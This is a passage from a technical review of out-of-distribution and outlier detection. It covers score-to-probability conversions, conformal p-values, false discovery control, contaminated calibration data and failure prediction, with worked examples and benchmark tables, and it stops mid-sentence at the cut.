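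Ordinary Gaussian scaling mostly gave worse probabilities for outliers than for inliers on all four measures. For outliers, every robust variant improved the Brier score overall, and most improved sharpness and refinement, but their calibration was worse than with ordinary Gaussian scaling. Linear scaling, the crudest method in the test, reduced the calibration error for outliers the most.

Röchner and colleagues illustrate the drawback for inliers with a nearest-neighbour detector on the Ionosphere dataset. Scaling by the median and nMAD reduced the errors for outliers but slightly increased those for inliers, and more inliers received intermediate probabilities. Across all 231 sets, combining the ordinary mean with the nMAD ranked best when the comparison gave equal weight to outliers and inliers, and to sharpness, refinement and calibration. This may be because, as in the ten scores above,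 the outliers raise the mean enough to keep the inlier at 0, while the small nMAD makes the probability rise quickly above that mean.

The experiment supports robust scaling for users who mainly want to avoid missing outliers. It doesn't show that the resulting values are well-calibrated probabilities, and the formula still contains no base rate.

### Estimating the missing quantities without labels

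Gao and Tan try to recover the outlier probability itself from unlabelled scores. Their first method assumes that it follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

P(OOD | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A s + B)))

Bayes' rule gives exactly this curve if the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. A sets how steep the curve is, and A and B together set where it crosses 0.5. With labels, an engineer could choose the values of A and B that make the labels most probable. Without labels, Gao and Tan use a form of the expectation-maximization algorithm. They label an input as an outlier if the current curve gives it a probability above 0.5, fit a new curve to those labels, and repeat until nothing changes.

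A single score always separates the guessed outliers from the guessed inliers, so a steeper curve always fits these labels better. This may help explain why Kriegel and colleagues found that the method tends to produce probabilities close to 0 and 1. The procedure can also label every input an inlier and then fit those labels perfectly.

The second method models how the scores of each group are distributed. It assumes that inlier scores follow an exponential distribution and outlier scores a normal one. It then estimates both distributions, along with the share α of outliers, from the combined scores:

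P(OOD | s) = α g(s) / [α g(s) + (1 − α) h(s)]

Here g is the normal density and h is the exponential density. This is Bayes' rule with α as the base rate, so unlike Gaussian scaling, the method includes every quantity the rule requires. But it has to infer them all from the shape of one histogram, and a different pair of assumed densities could divide the same histogram differently.

Gao and Tan based the two shapes on histograms of nearest-neighbour distances in synthetic data. They also offer a proof that the distance between a uniformly distributed point and a normally distributed one is normally distributed. This can't be exactly true, because a distance is never negative. They present the normal shape only as a reasonable assumption.

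The assumption can produce misleading probabilities at high scores, where the normal density for outliers falls faster than the exponential density for inliers. Suppose 5% of points are outliers, with a mean score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and inlier scores have a mean of 0.2. The formula gives a score of 0.75 an outlier probability of 61%, but gives scores of 0.5 and 1.0 only 6.5% each. The conversion then treats the most extreme points as probable inliers, which can damage a good ranking.

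The fitting can also fail. Kriegel and colleagues report that the mixture method often converged to a model with no outliers or only outliers. With the DB-Outlier detector on handwritten digits, its error was 50.0%, compared with 21.4% for Gaussian scaling. Giving every point the same probability would also produce an error of 50.0%. According to *Class MixtureModelOutlierScaling*, a documentation page for the data-mining library ELKI, the method often fits the normal distribution to the inliers instead of the outliers. Kriegel and colleagues used ELKI for their experiments, so the two reports may not be independent.

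### The best conversion depends on its use

Gao and Tan tested both methods on six datasets with a nearest-neighbour detector. In one test, they labelled every input with a probability above 0.5 as an outlier. For comparison, they chose a threshold by eye, at the bend, or "knee", in a plot of the sorted scores. They graded the labels by the F-measure, which is high only if both precision and the detection rate are high. In another test, they combined the probabilities from ten detectors and measured the AUROC of the result.

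| Dataset | F-measure, knee | F-measure, mixture | F-measure, sigmoid | Combined AUROC, mixture | Combined AUROC, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.633 | 0.794 | 0.870 | 0.959 | 0.883 |
| Opt | 0.651 | 0.816 | 0.912 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| SVMguide1 | 0.626 | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Cancer | 0.618 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Lpr | 0.526 | 0.699 | 0.626 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
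| Shuttle | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.689 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

Both conversions gave better labels than the knee on every dataset, which is good evidence that even rough probabilities can help in choosing a threshold. The sigmoid gave better labels than the mixture on five of the six datasets, but the mixture was better for combining detectors, also on five. The mixture's advantage is weaker than it looks, because the differences in AUROC were below 0.01 on every dataset except Letter.

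Gao and Tan suggest that the reversal may occur because a label depends only on whether the probability is above or below 0.5, whereas combining detectors also uses its exact value. They expected the mixture's probabilities to be more accurate because it models the two groups separately, but left the question for later work. In *Evaluating outlier probabilities*, Röchner and colleagues take the reversal to mean that success in one task doesn't show that probabilities are good in general, so they evaluate the probabilities directly. They found that conversions with better outlier probabilities tended to give better labels at a threshold of 0.5.

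### Conversions with labelled outliers

When some outliers have labels, engineers can use them to fit the conversion. Platt scaling does this by choosing A and B in the same sigmoid that Gao and Tan use. It has only two parameters, which helps when labels are scarce, but its probabilities can be badly wrong if the true relationship between score and probability isn't S-shaped.

Isotonic regression requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled inputs by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring one contains a larger share of outliers. Each input's fitted probability is the share of outliers in its group. If six inputs in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means outlier, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The final probability of 1 rests on only two inputs, which shows the method's weakness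 with small samples.

In Gao and Tan's experiments, adding labelled examples usually improved the probabilities. They sorted the probabilities into bins and compared each bin's average with its actual share of outliers. Linearly scaled scores matched the actual shares poorly. The label-free conversion came closer, though the difference was "still quite large", and adding labelled examples brought most bins even closer. With labels for 10% of the data, each method's F-measure rose on four of the six datasets.

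Outliers are rare by definition, so a labelled sample may contain only a handful. In *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores*, Röchner and colleagues note that standard calibration methods may not give good probabilities for a rare class. They describe a remedy from earlier work on classification, which draws many balanced samples by discarding most of the common class, fits a sigmoid to each and averages the results. This improves the probabilities for the rare class without making those for the common class drastically worse. But a curve fitted to a balanced sample reflects a base rate of 50%, so when outliers are rare it will overstate the chance that an input is one unless it is corrected.

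The same few labels could also improve the detector. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared detectors designed for scarce labels with general-purpose classifiers. On tabular data with 1% of the anomalies labelled, the specialised detector DevNet had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.555, against 0.521 for the classifier CatBoost. With 10% labelled, CatBoost did better, with 0.715 against 0.666. But labels used in training can't give an unbiased check of the resulting probabilities, because a model's scores usually separate its own training examples better than new ones. An engineer with forty labelled outliers must therefore decide how to split them between training and calibration.

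## The case for calibrating only the false-alarm rate

Turning a score into an outlier probability requires a base rate and some knowledge of how OOD inputs score. Engineers often have neither, but they usually have plenty of ID inputs. With these they can estimate how often an ID input would score at least as high as a given input, without further assumptions about the scores. Conformal methods do this by counting held-out ID scores, so unlike Gaussian scaling they don't require the scores to be normally distributed. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, describe OOD detection and conformal prediction as complementary, since researchers design scores in the first field and interpret them with methods from the second.

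### Conformal p-values

The conformal p-value from the first section is p = (1 + k) / (n + 1), where n is the number of held-out ID scores and k is how many of them are at or above the new score. If four of 999 held-out scores are at or above the new score, p is 5/1000, or 0.005.

The guarantee behind this number depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed collection.

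If the 999 held-out scores and the score of a new ID input are equally likely to fall in any order, and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. Its p-value is at most 0.005 exactly when it is among the top five, which happens with probability 5/1000. The same argument shows that, for any threshold t, an ID input gets a p-value of at most t with probability at most t. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they can only lower the false-alarm rate.

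This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that returned random numbers would also have valid p-values, but it would flag OOD inputs no more often than ID inputs. The argument requires held-out inputs that the detector wasn't trained on, because training inputs tend to get lower scores. It also fails if the ID data change after calibration.

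The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored above all 999 others would get a p-value of 0, although one ID input in 1,000 scores that high. It also means that p cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), however strange the input is.

Anyone who copies the formula from a paper should check whether high or low scores indicate outliers. In Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, low scores indicate outliers, so the formula counts held-out scores at or below the new one. Novello and colleagues give OOD inputs high scores, but their formula also counts scores at or below the new one. This contradicts their definition of the exact p-value as the chance that an ID input scores at least as high as the new one. As printed, their formula would give the input in the example a p-value of 0.996. The inequality is probably a misprint,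 because they later relate the p-value to the false-alarm rate in the right direction.

A p-value doesn't account for the base rate of OOD inputs, so a p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean that an input has a 99.5% chance of being OOD. If a detector receives 10,000 ID inputs a day and flags every input with a p-value of at most 0.005, it will raise about 50 false alarms a day. If it also receives ten OOD inputs a day, at most about one in six flagged inputs will be OOD.

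*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses 1 − p, where p is a p-value, as its OOD score and says that higher values indicate "a higher likelihood of being OOD". That may be true of the ranking, but a reader could mistake a score of 0.995 for the probability that an input is OOD. The paper then uses the score to set a threshold for a chosen error rate on ID inputs, which a p-value can support.

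### How much the false-alarm rate depends on the calibration set

The guarantee described so far is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs. Bates and colleagues call this marginal validity and point out that it may not satisfy someone who has only one calibration set. If the scores in that set happen to be unusually low, new inputs will get p-values that are too small for as long as the set is in use.

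The size of this effect is known exactly. Suppose the detector flags inputs with p ≤ α, and let ℓ be (n + 1)α rounded down. An input is then flagged if it scores above the ℓ-th highest held-out score. If the scores have a continuous distribution and the ID inputs are independent, the real false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution:

real false-alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

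Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. Its standard deviation shows how far a typical calibration set misses:

| Held-out ID inputs | Nominal false-alarm rate | Standard deviation of the real rate | As a share of the nominal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2.1 points | 43% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.7 points | 14% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.2 points | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.3 points | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 points | 32% |

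If engineers each calibrated on 100 held-out inputs at a nominal rate of 5%, about one in eight would have a real rate above 7.5%. The relative error depends mainly on nα, the number of held-out scores expected above the threshold, so 10,000 inputs give a precise 5% rate but a rough 0.1% rate. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the same point about conformal prediction in general, where the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, and its tail gives the probability of an unfavourable calibration sample.

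Novello and colleagues checked the theory on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with about 530,000 extra images. They split these images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and set the nominal false-alarm rate to 10%. For each set, they measured the real rate on the more than 520,000 remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had nearly the parameters the theory predicts. The predicted standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points, so with this much data and such a high nominal rate, an unlucky calibration set should shift the real rate only slightly.

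For smaller calibration sets or lower false-alarm rates, Bates and colleagues offer calibration-conditional p-values. The engineer chooses a tolerance δ, such as 10%. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the real false-alarm rate is at most t simultaneously for every threshold t, so the engineer can choose the threshold after seeing the data.

The method replaces each ordinary p-value with a larger one, taken from a set of upper bounds that hold for all ranks at once with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 held-out inputs and δ = 10%, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.005. The detector therefore flags fewer inputs and misses more OOD inputs.

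### Correcting benchmark results

Benchmarks also estimate false-alarm rates from a limited number of ID inputs, so their AUROC and FPR95 values can be too favourable by chance. Novello and colleagues replace each estimated false-alarm rate on the ROC curve with an upper bound of the same kind, and call the area under the new curve the conformal AUROC. They applied this to 18 detectors from OpenOOD with δ = 1%. Some results, where "near" OOD images resemble the ID images more than "far" ones do:

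| ID dataset and OOD group | Detector | AUROC | Conformal AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | Nearest neighbour | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, near | Maximum softmax probability | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | Maximum softmax probability | 80.4% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet-200, far | Nearest neighbour | 93.5% | 92.3% |

The correction usually lowered results by one or two percentage points. Novello and colleagues note that new detectors often lead such benchmarks by a fraction of a point. For far OOD images on CIFAR-10, for example, the best two detectors were 0.04 points apart, and the correction lowered each result by about 0.9. This doesn't prove that the lead is due to chance, because both detectors scored the same ID images and an unlucky sample could affect them in similar ways. In all six comparisons, the detector that was best before the correction was still best after it.

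They also corrected FPR95, defined here as the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the correction raised it from 34.5% to 36.7% on near OOD images for CIFAR-10, and from 26.5% to 29.7% on far OOD images for ImageNet-200. These corrections account only for uncertainty from the ID sample. The detection rate is also estimated from a limited set of OOD images, but the method does not correct it.

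The corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets, many of them small. On its Hepatitis dataset, the correction with δ = 5% lowered the AUROC of the isolation forest, a common detector, from 0.70 to 0.54. The corrected value is a conservative bound rather than a better estimate, but it shows how little a test set this small can establish.

### Limiting false alarms in a batch

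An operator who reviews flagged inputs may care more about what share of them are ID than about what share of ID inputs are flagged. The expected value of the first share is the false discovery rate, where the share counts as 0 if nothing in a batch is flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level α without requiring the base rate to be known.

For a batch of m inputs, the procedure works as follows:

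1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose ten inputs have p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.019, 0.028, 0.095, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and α is 10%. The fourth value, 0.028, is below its limit of 0.04. The fifth, 0.095, is above its limit of 0.05, and all later values exceed theirs, so the procedure flags the first four inputs.

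Suppose the detector flags every input with a p-value of at most t. Even if all m inputs were ID, it would flag only about mt of them. If it flags k inputs in total, the share of false alarms is therefore at most about mt/k, which equals α when t = αk/m. The procedure does not need the base rate because this bound holds however many of the inputs are ID.

Standard proofs for this procedure assume independent p-values, but conformal p-values from the same calibration set are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values in the batch tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the false discovery rate is at most π₀α, where π₀ is the share of ID inputs in the batch, provided that the ID inputs are independent and scores don't tie.

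Other procedures can fail, such as Fisher's combination test, which merges all the p-values in a batch to test whether the batch contains any outliers. At a nominal 5% level, it raises a false alarm in about 20.5% of batches without outliers when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs.

The procedure can also estimate π₀ from the batch. Storey's correction bases the estimate on the large p-values, most of which belong to ID inputs. Half of all ID inputs should have p-values above 0.5, so if 450 of 1,000 p-values are that high, about 900 of the inputs are probably ID, and the estimate of π₀ is 0.9. The estimate tends to be too high because some OOD inputs also get large p-values. Running the procedure at α divided by the estimate lets it flag slightly more inputs.

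Bates and colleagues tested the corrected procedure on real datasets with an isolation forest, up to 2,000 calibration inputs and test sets containing 10% outliers. The target false discovery rate was 20%. In four of the seven datasets, the results were:

| Dataset | Ordinary p-values: average false discovery rate | Ordinary: rate exceeded by one calibration set in ten | Ordinary: outliers found | Conditional p-values: rate exceeded by one calibration set in ten | Conditional: outliers found |
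|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |

Ordinary p-values met the target false-alarm rate on average, to within sampling error, but some calibration sets led to clearly higher rates. Conditional p-values largely prevented this. They missed almost no additional outliers on Shuttle, where outliers are easy to find, but lost most of the detections on Digits. An engineer with a weak detector may reasonably prefer ordinary p-values.

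A small calibration set can also make rare outliers impossible to flag. With 999 held-out inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001. In a batch of 1,000 with α = 10%, an input flagged on its own would need a p-value of at most 0.0001. The procedure therefore can't flag even an obvious outlier unless at least nine other inputs also have small enough p-values.

### Why a false discovery rate is not a probability for one input

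A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over the flagged inputs, so an individual input's chance of being OOD can be above or below 90%. Suppose the procedure flags the 40 of 1,000 inputs with p-values up to 0.004, and nearly all of the 1,000 are ID. About two false alarms will have p-values below 0.002, and about two will have p-values between 0.002 and 0.004. If 30 of the flagged inputs have p-values below 0.002 and ten have p-values above it, about one in 15 of the first group and one in five of the second are false alarms.

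Whether an input is flagged also depends on the rest of the batch. In the batch of ten above, the input with a p-value of 0.028 is flagged. If the other nine p-values were all above 0.1, it would not be flagged, because its p-value would have to be at most 0.01.

The average over batches can mislead too. Suppose only one batch in 100 contains OOD inputs. With α = 10%, the procedure may flag something in about ten of the other 99, and all of those alarms are false. The false discovery rate stays within 10% because the many batches without alarms count as 0, but most batches with alarms contain no OOD inputs. The probability that a batch with an alarm contains OOD inputs therefore depends on the base rate, which the procedure did not need.

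*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) criticizes existing methods for mainly controlling this average, and bounds the actual share of false alarms among the selected inputs. Such a bound is more informative about the batch at hand, but it still describes a group of inputs.

### Outliers in the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that the calibration set contains only ID inputs. In practice, a collection of legitimate bank transactions may include some undetected fraud. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes the detector too cautious. For n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers in the calibration set, they prove that

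false-alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F)

Here F is the expected share of the contaminating outliers that score at or below the detector's threshold. Suppose there are 970 inliers and 30 outliers, α is 5%, and all 30 outliers score above the threshold. The bound is then about 2.1%. About 50 calibration scores are at or above the threshold, but 30 of them belong to outliers, so only about 20 of the 970 inliers score that high. The detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more outliers.

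Low-scoring outliers have the opposite effect, because they enlarge the calibration set without adding high scores. If 500 of 1,000 calibration inputs were outliers with very low scores, a nominal 5% threshold would flag about 10% of ID inputs. An attacker who can add data to the calibration set could exploit this. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* also proves that high-scoring contamination can only raise the p-values of ordinary events. It states that the proof fails if the contamination is adversarial, scores low or enters the detector's training data.

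Deleting the highest calibration scores without checking them is risky because some belong to unusual inliers, and removing those makes the p-values of similar new inliers too small. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which a person labels the highest-scoring calibration inputs and the engineer removes only the confirmed outliers.

They tested it with 50 labels on six image datasets, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Both the training and calibration data were contaminated. The average results were:

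| Treatment of the calibration set | False-alarm rate, 1% contamination | False-alarm rate, 3% contamination | False-alarm rate, 5% contamination | Detection rate relative to no cleaning, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest scores deleted without labels | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All outliers removed (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

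Label-Trim recovered most of the lost detections and kept the false-alarm rate at or below the target. Deleting the highest scores without labelling them found more outliers, but only by exceeding the permitted false-alarm rate. A small clean calibration set, built by spending the 50 labels on random inputs, found no outliers because its smallest possible p-value was about 2%.

The proof for Label-Trim requires the number of labels to be at most α(n + 1), so 50 labels at a 2% target need at least 2,499 calibration inputs. In a test on the Shuttle data, the false-alarm rate stayed under control even with more labels than the proof allows. But if many outliers remain, the method is too conservative.

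Without labels, an engineer can assume that at most b calibration inputs are contaminated and correct for the worst case. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), a method for finding anomalies in texts collected over time, does this by counting only n − b of the n calibration inputs in the denominator of the p-value. If two of 35 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 3/36, or 0.083. Allowing for five contaminated inputs raises it to 3/31, or 0.097. The true number of contaminated inputs is unknown in the paper's Amazon application, so the paper treats b as an assumption to vary.

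### Separate rates for different kinds of input

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate over all ID inputs can have a much higher rate for some groups of them. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, studied systems that draw a box around each object in an image. ID objects in small boxes, or in boxes cut off by the edge of the image, tend to get scores more typical of outliers. When they compared every box with the same set of ID scores at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate ranged from 0% to 37% across groups on BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes.

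The range narrowed to between 2.6% and 5.3% when each box was compared only with ID boxes of similar size that matched it in touching or not touching the edge. Grouping by size alone was not enough, as one group still had a rate of 36%.

The change also improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 74.2% to 91.8% on PASCAL-VOC, another image dataset. Converting all scores to p-values with the same increasing function would have left AUROC unchanged, but here the same raw score gives different p-values in different groups. Calibrating the false-alarm rate can therefore help a detector separate ID from OOD inputs when its scores depend on something irrelevant, such as box size.

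The guarantee for each group is only approximate in this system because the reference boxes come from the object detector's training images and boxes in the same image are not independent. On PASCAL-VOC, the false-alarm rate still reached 7.4% in one group. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops "localized" p-values for a related problem where an input may be novel only given its context.

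Grouping also divides the calibration data. If an engineer splits 1,000 held-out inputs evenly into eight groups, each has only 125, and the real false-alarm rate in each group again has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points when the nominal rate is 5%.

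## The case for predicting model failure instead of unfamiliarity

Conformal p-values and outlier probabilities both describe where an input may have come from, but someone who has to act on the model's output usually wants to know whether that output is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that OOD detection is only a proxy for error detection, based on the belief that a network works well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. They propose judging safety monitors directly by the model errors they catch.

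### Out-of-model-scope detection

Write f(x) for the model's output on input x and Ω(x) for the correct output. Guérin and colleagues define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging the inputs outside this set. A perfect monitor would flag x exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x), but a real monitor has no access to Ω(x). At best, it can output a failure probability, which is the chance that an input with a given score lies outside the scope.

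Since a model can be wrong about ID inputs and right about OOD inputs, even an ideal OOD detector accepts some wrong predictions and rejects some correct ones. If the OOD inputs all belong to new classes, the detector rejects no correct predictions, because every label the model can predict for them is wrong.

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps to show how hard it is to say where OOD inputs begin. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. A benchmark builder has to decide which of these factors count as OOD. If factor 2 does, a perfect OOD detector rejects about four correct predictions for each wrong one at that brightness.

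Failure labels avoid that decision, but they aren't always clear-cut either. Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether one heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog. When a model predicts a number, engineers have to decide how large an error must be to count as a failure.

### Splitting the failure probability

An input with score s is either OOD or ID, so its failure probability has two parts:

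P(failure | s) = P(OOD | s) × P(failure | OOD, s) + P(ID | s) × P(failure | ID, s)

The probability that the model fails on an input with a given score is the sum of two terms. The first is the outlier probability multiplied by the chance that the model fails on OOD inputs with that score. The second is the probability that the input is ID multiplied by the chance that the model fails on ID inputs with that score. The outlier probability equals the failure probability if, for example, the model is always wrong on OOD inputs and never wrong on ID inputs.

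Take the detector from the first section, which flags 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. At a base rate of 1%, a flagged input has a 15.4% chance of being OOD. Suppose the model is wrong on 15% of the flagged ID inputs. Per 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 4,950 ID inputs, of which about 743 fail, and 900 OOD inputs. How many of those 900 fail depends on what they are. With the error rates from the brightness test:

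| OOD inputs | Share on which the model fails | Failures among the 900 flagged | Chance that a flagged prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes, brightness factor 2 | 19.6% | 176 | 16% |
| Known classes, brightness factor 3 | 44.8% | 403 | 20% |
| Known classes, brightness factor 4 | 62.1% | 559 | 22% |
| New classes | 100% | 900 | 28% |

The outlier probability is 15.4% in every row. In the first row, about four-fifths of the flagged inputs that the model gets wrong are ID. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of every kind of OOD input, but a real detector would probably catch fewer of the mildly brightened images.

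The detector also misses most of the model's errors on ID inputs. If the model is wrong on 6.3% of all 99,000 ID inputs, as it was on the original CIFAR-10 images, it makes about 6,240 errors. The detector flags only 743 of them, or 12%.

### Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They used three image datasets as ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of these contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, small changes designed to cause errors. They tested each pairing with two network architectures, for a total of 54 scenarios. They knew which inputs were OOD, so they could simulate a detector that flags all of them and nothing else.

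In the median new-class scenario, this detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors, and all the errors it missed were on ID inputs. In scenarios with changed images or attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

These shares depend on the mix of test inputs. If the model fails on every OOD input and on a share e of ID inputs, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

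π / [π + (1 − π) e]

With e = 6.3% and equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the detector catches 94% of errors, which is near the reported median. When 1% of inputs are OOD, it catches 14%. The 7% figure therefore understates the problem for systems that rarely receive OOD inputs. The finding dates from 2022, but better detectors can't overturn it because it already assumes a perfect one. A more accurate classifier would make fewer errors for the detector to miss.

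Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores. The monitor that caught the largest share of errors, Outside-the-Box, did not catch the largest share of OOD inputs. It records the range of the network's internal values on training images and flags any input that produces values outside that range.

A monitor can also be fitted to the wrong examples, because training images that the network misclassified are usually treated as normal. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

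### Methods that make errors harder to detect

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested whether methods designed for calibration or OOD detection also help to find errors on ID inputs. They measured failure AUROC, the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a lower confidence than a random correct one. Their baseline was the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network. Some results for one architecture, ResNet110:

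| Method | Purpose | Failure AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Failure AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | – | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Focal loss | Calibration | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| Mixup | Calibration | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Label smoothing | Calibration | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Outlier exposure | OOD detection | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| LogitNorm | OOD detection | 88.8% | 79.6% |
| Energy | OOD detection | 84.7% | 76.8% |
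| ODIN | OOD detection | 79.5% | 69.0% |

Only focal loss, which makes training concentrate on hard examples, beat the baseline, and it did so only slightly and only on CIFAR-10. The methods did improve calibration, as intended. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the expected calibration error from 15.0% to 5.7%.

Zhu and colleagues explain that calibration methods such as label smoothing mostly lower the network's confidence, even in correct predictions. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it can make right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. Label smoothing therefore improved calibration but worsened ranking. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had already found that label smoothing lowered failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 9 points with each of four architectures.

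For OOD methods, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* gives a different explanation, which is that the best rule for avoiding errors on ID inputs can reject quite different inputs from the best rule for detecting OOD inputs. The first is Chow's rule, which rejects an input if its most probable class is too uncertain. The second rejects an input if the ratio of its OOD likelihood to its ID likelihood is high.

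Suppose that inputs are single numbers, and that two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. OOD inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the model is always wrong on them. For an ideal classifier, three inputs compare as follows:

| Input | Chance of error if the input is ID | Likelihood ratio | Failure probability, base rate 1% | Failure probability, base rate 0.01% |
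|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (centre of a class) | 0.03% | 0.25 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 0 (midway between the classes) | 50% | 0.93 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 (far beyond one class) | almost 0 | 747 | 88% | 7% |

The classifier does no better than chance at 0. At 6 it is almost certainly right if the input is ID, but at a base rate of 1% the input is probably OOD. A monitor based on the classifier's confidence flags the input at 0 first, while an OOD detector flags the one at 6 first.

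The last two columns show that the base rate can change how inputs rank by failure probability, although it never changes how they rank by outlier probability. At a base rate of 1%, the input at 6 is the most likely of the three to fail, but at 0.01% the input at 0 is the most likely. Ranking inputs by their chance of failure therefore requires at least a rough idea of the base rate.

The mix of inputs may also explain why the two sets of experiments disagree about ReAct, an OOD method that clips a network's largest internal values before computing a score such as energy. In the tests by Guérin and colleagues, which included OOD inputs, ReAct helped to detect the network's errors. In the other set's test of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, which counted only errors on ID inputs, it lowered failure AUROC from 84.7% with the plain energy score to 79.9%.

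### Grading the model together with its monitor

Failure AUROC has a weakness when a method changes the model. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that each model then has its own set of errors. A method can therefore raise its AUROC by causing the model to make extra errors that are easy to detect.

They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all confidence thresholds. Suppose a model makes four predictions, and the third most confident one is wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. If the wrong prediction had the lowest confidence, the average would be 6.3%. Additional errors usually raise AURC even if the monitor gives them low confidence.

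ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a better failure AUROC on CIFAR-100 than a baseline that averages the softmax outputs of 50 randomly thinned copies of the network. But the baseline's training also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better AURC, at 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

Papers often multiply AURC by 1,000, which can mislead. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* describes label smoothing as raising AURC by "16.37 percentages" on CIFAR-10. AURC actually rose from 0.95% to 2.59%, about 1.6 percentage points.

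Jaeger and colleagues also object to the labels in OOD benchmarks, which reward a detector for accepting every ID input, including those that the model gets wrong. Their own study used failure labels and many kinds of changed data. None of the methods they took from the literature beat simple softmax baselines across the whole range. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, for example, two scores had these values of AURC:

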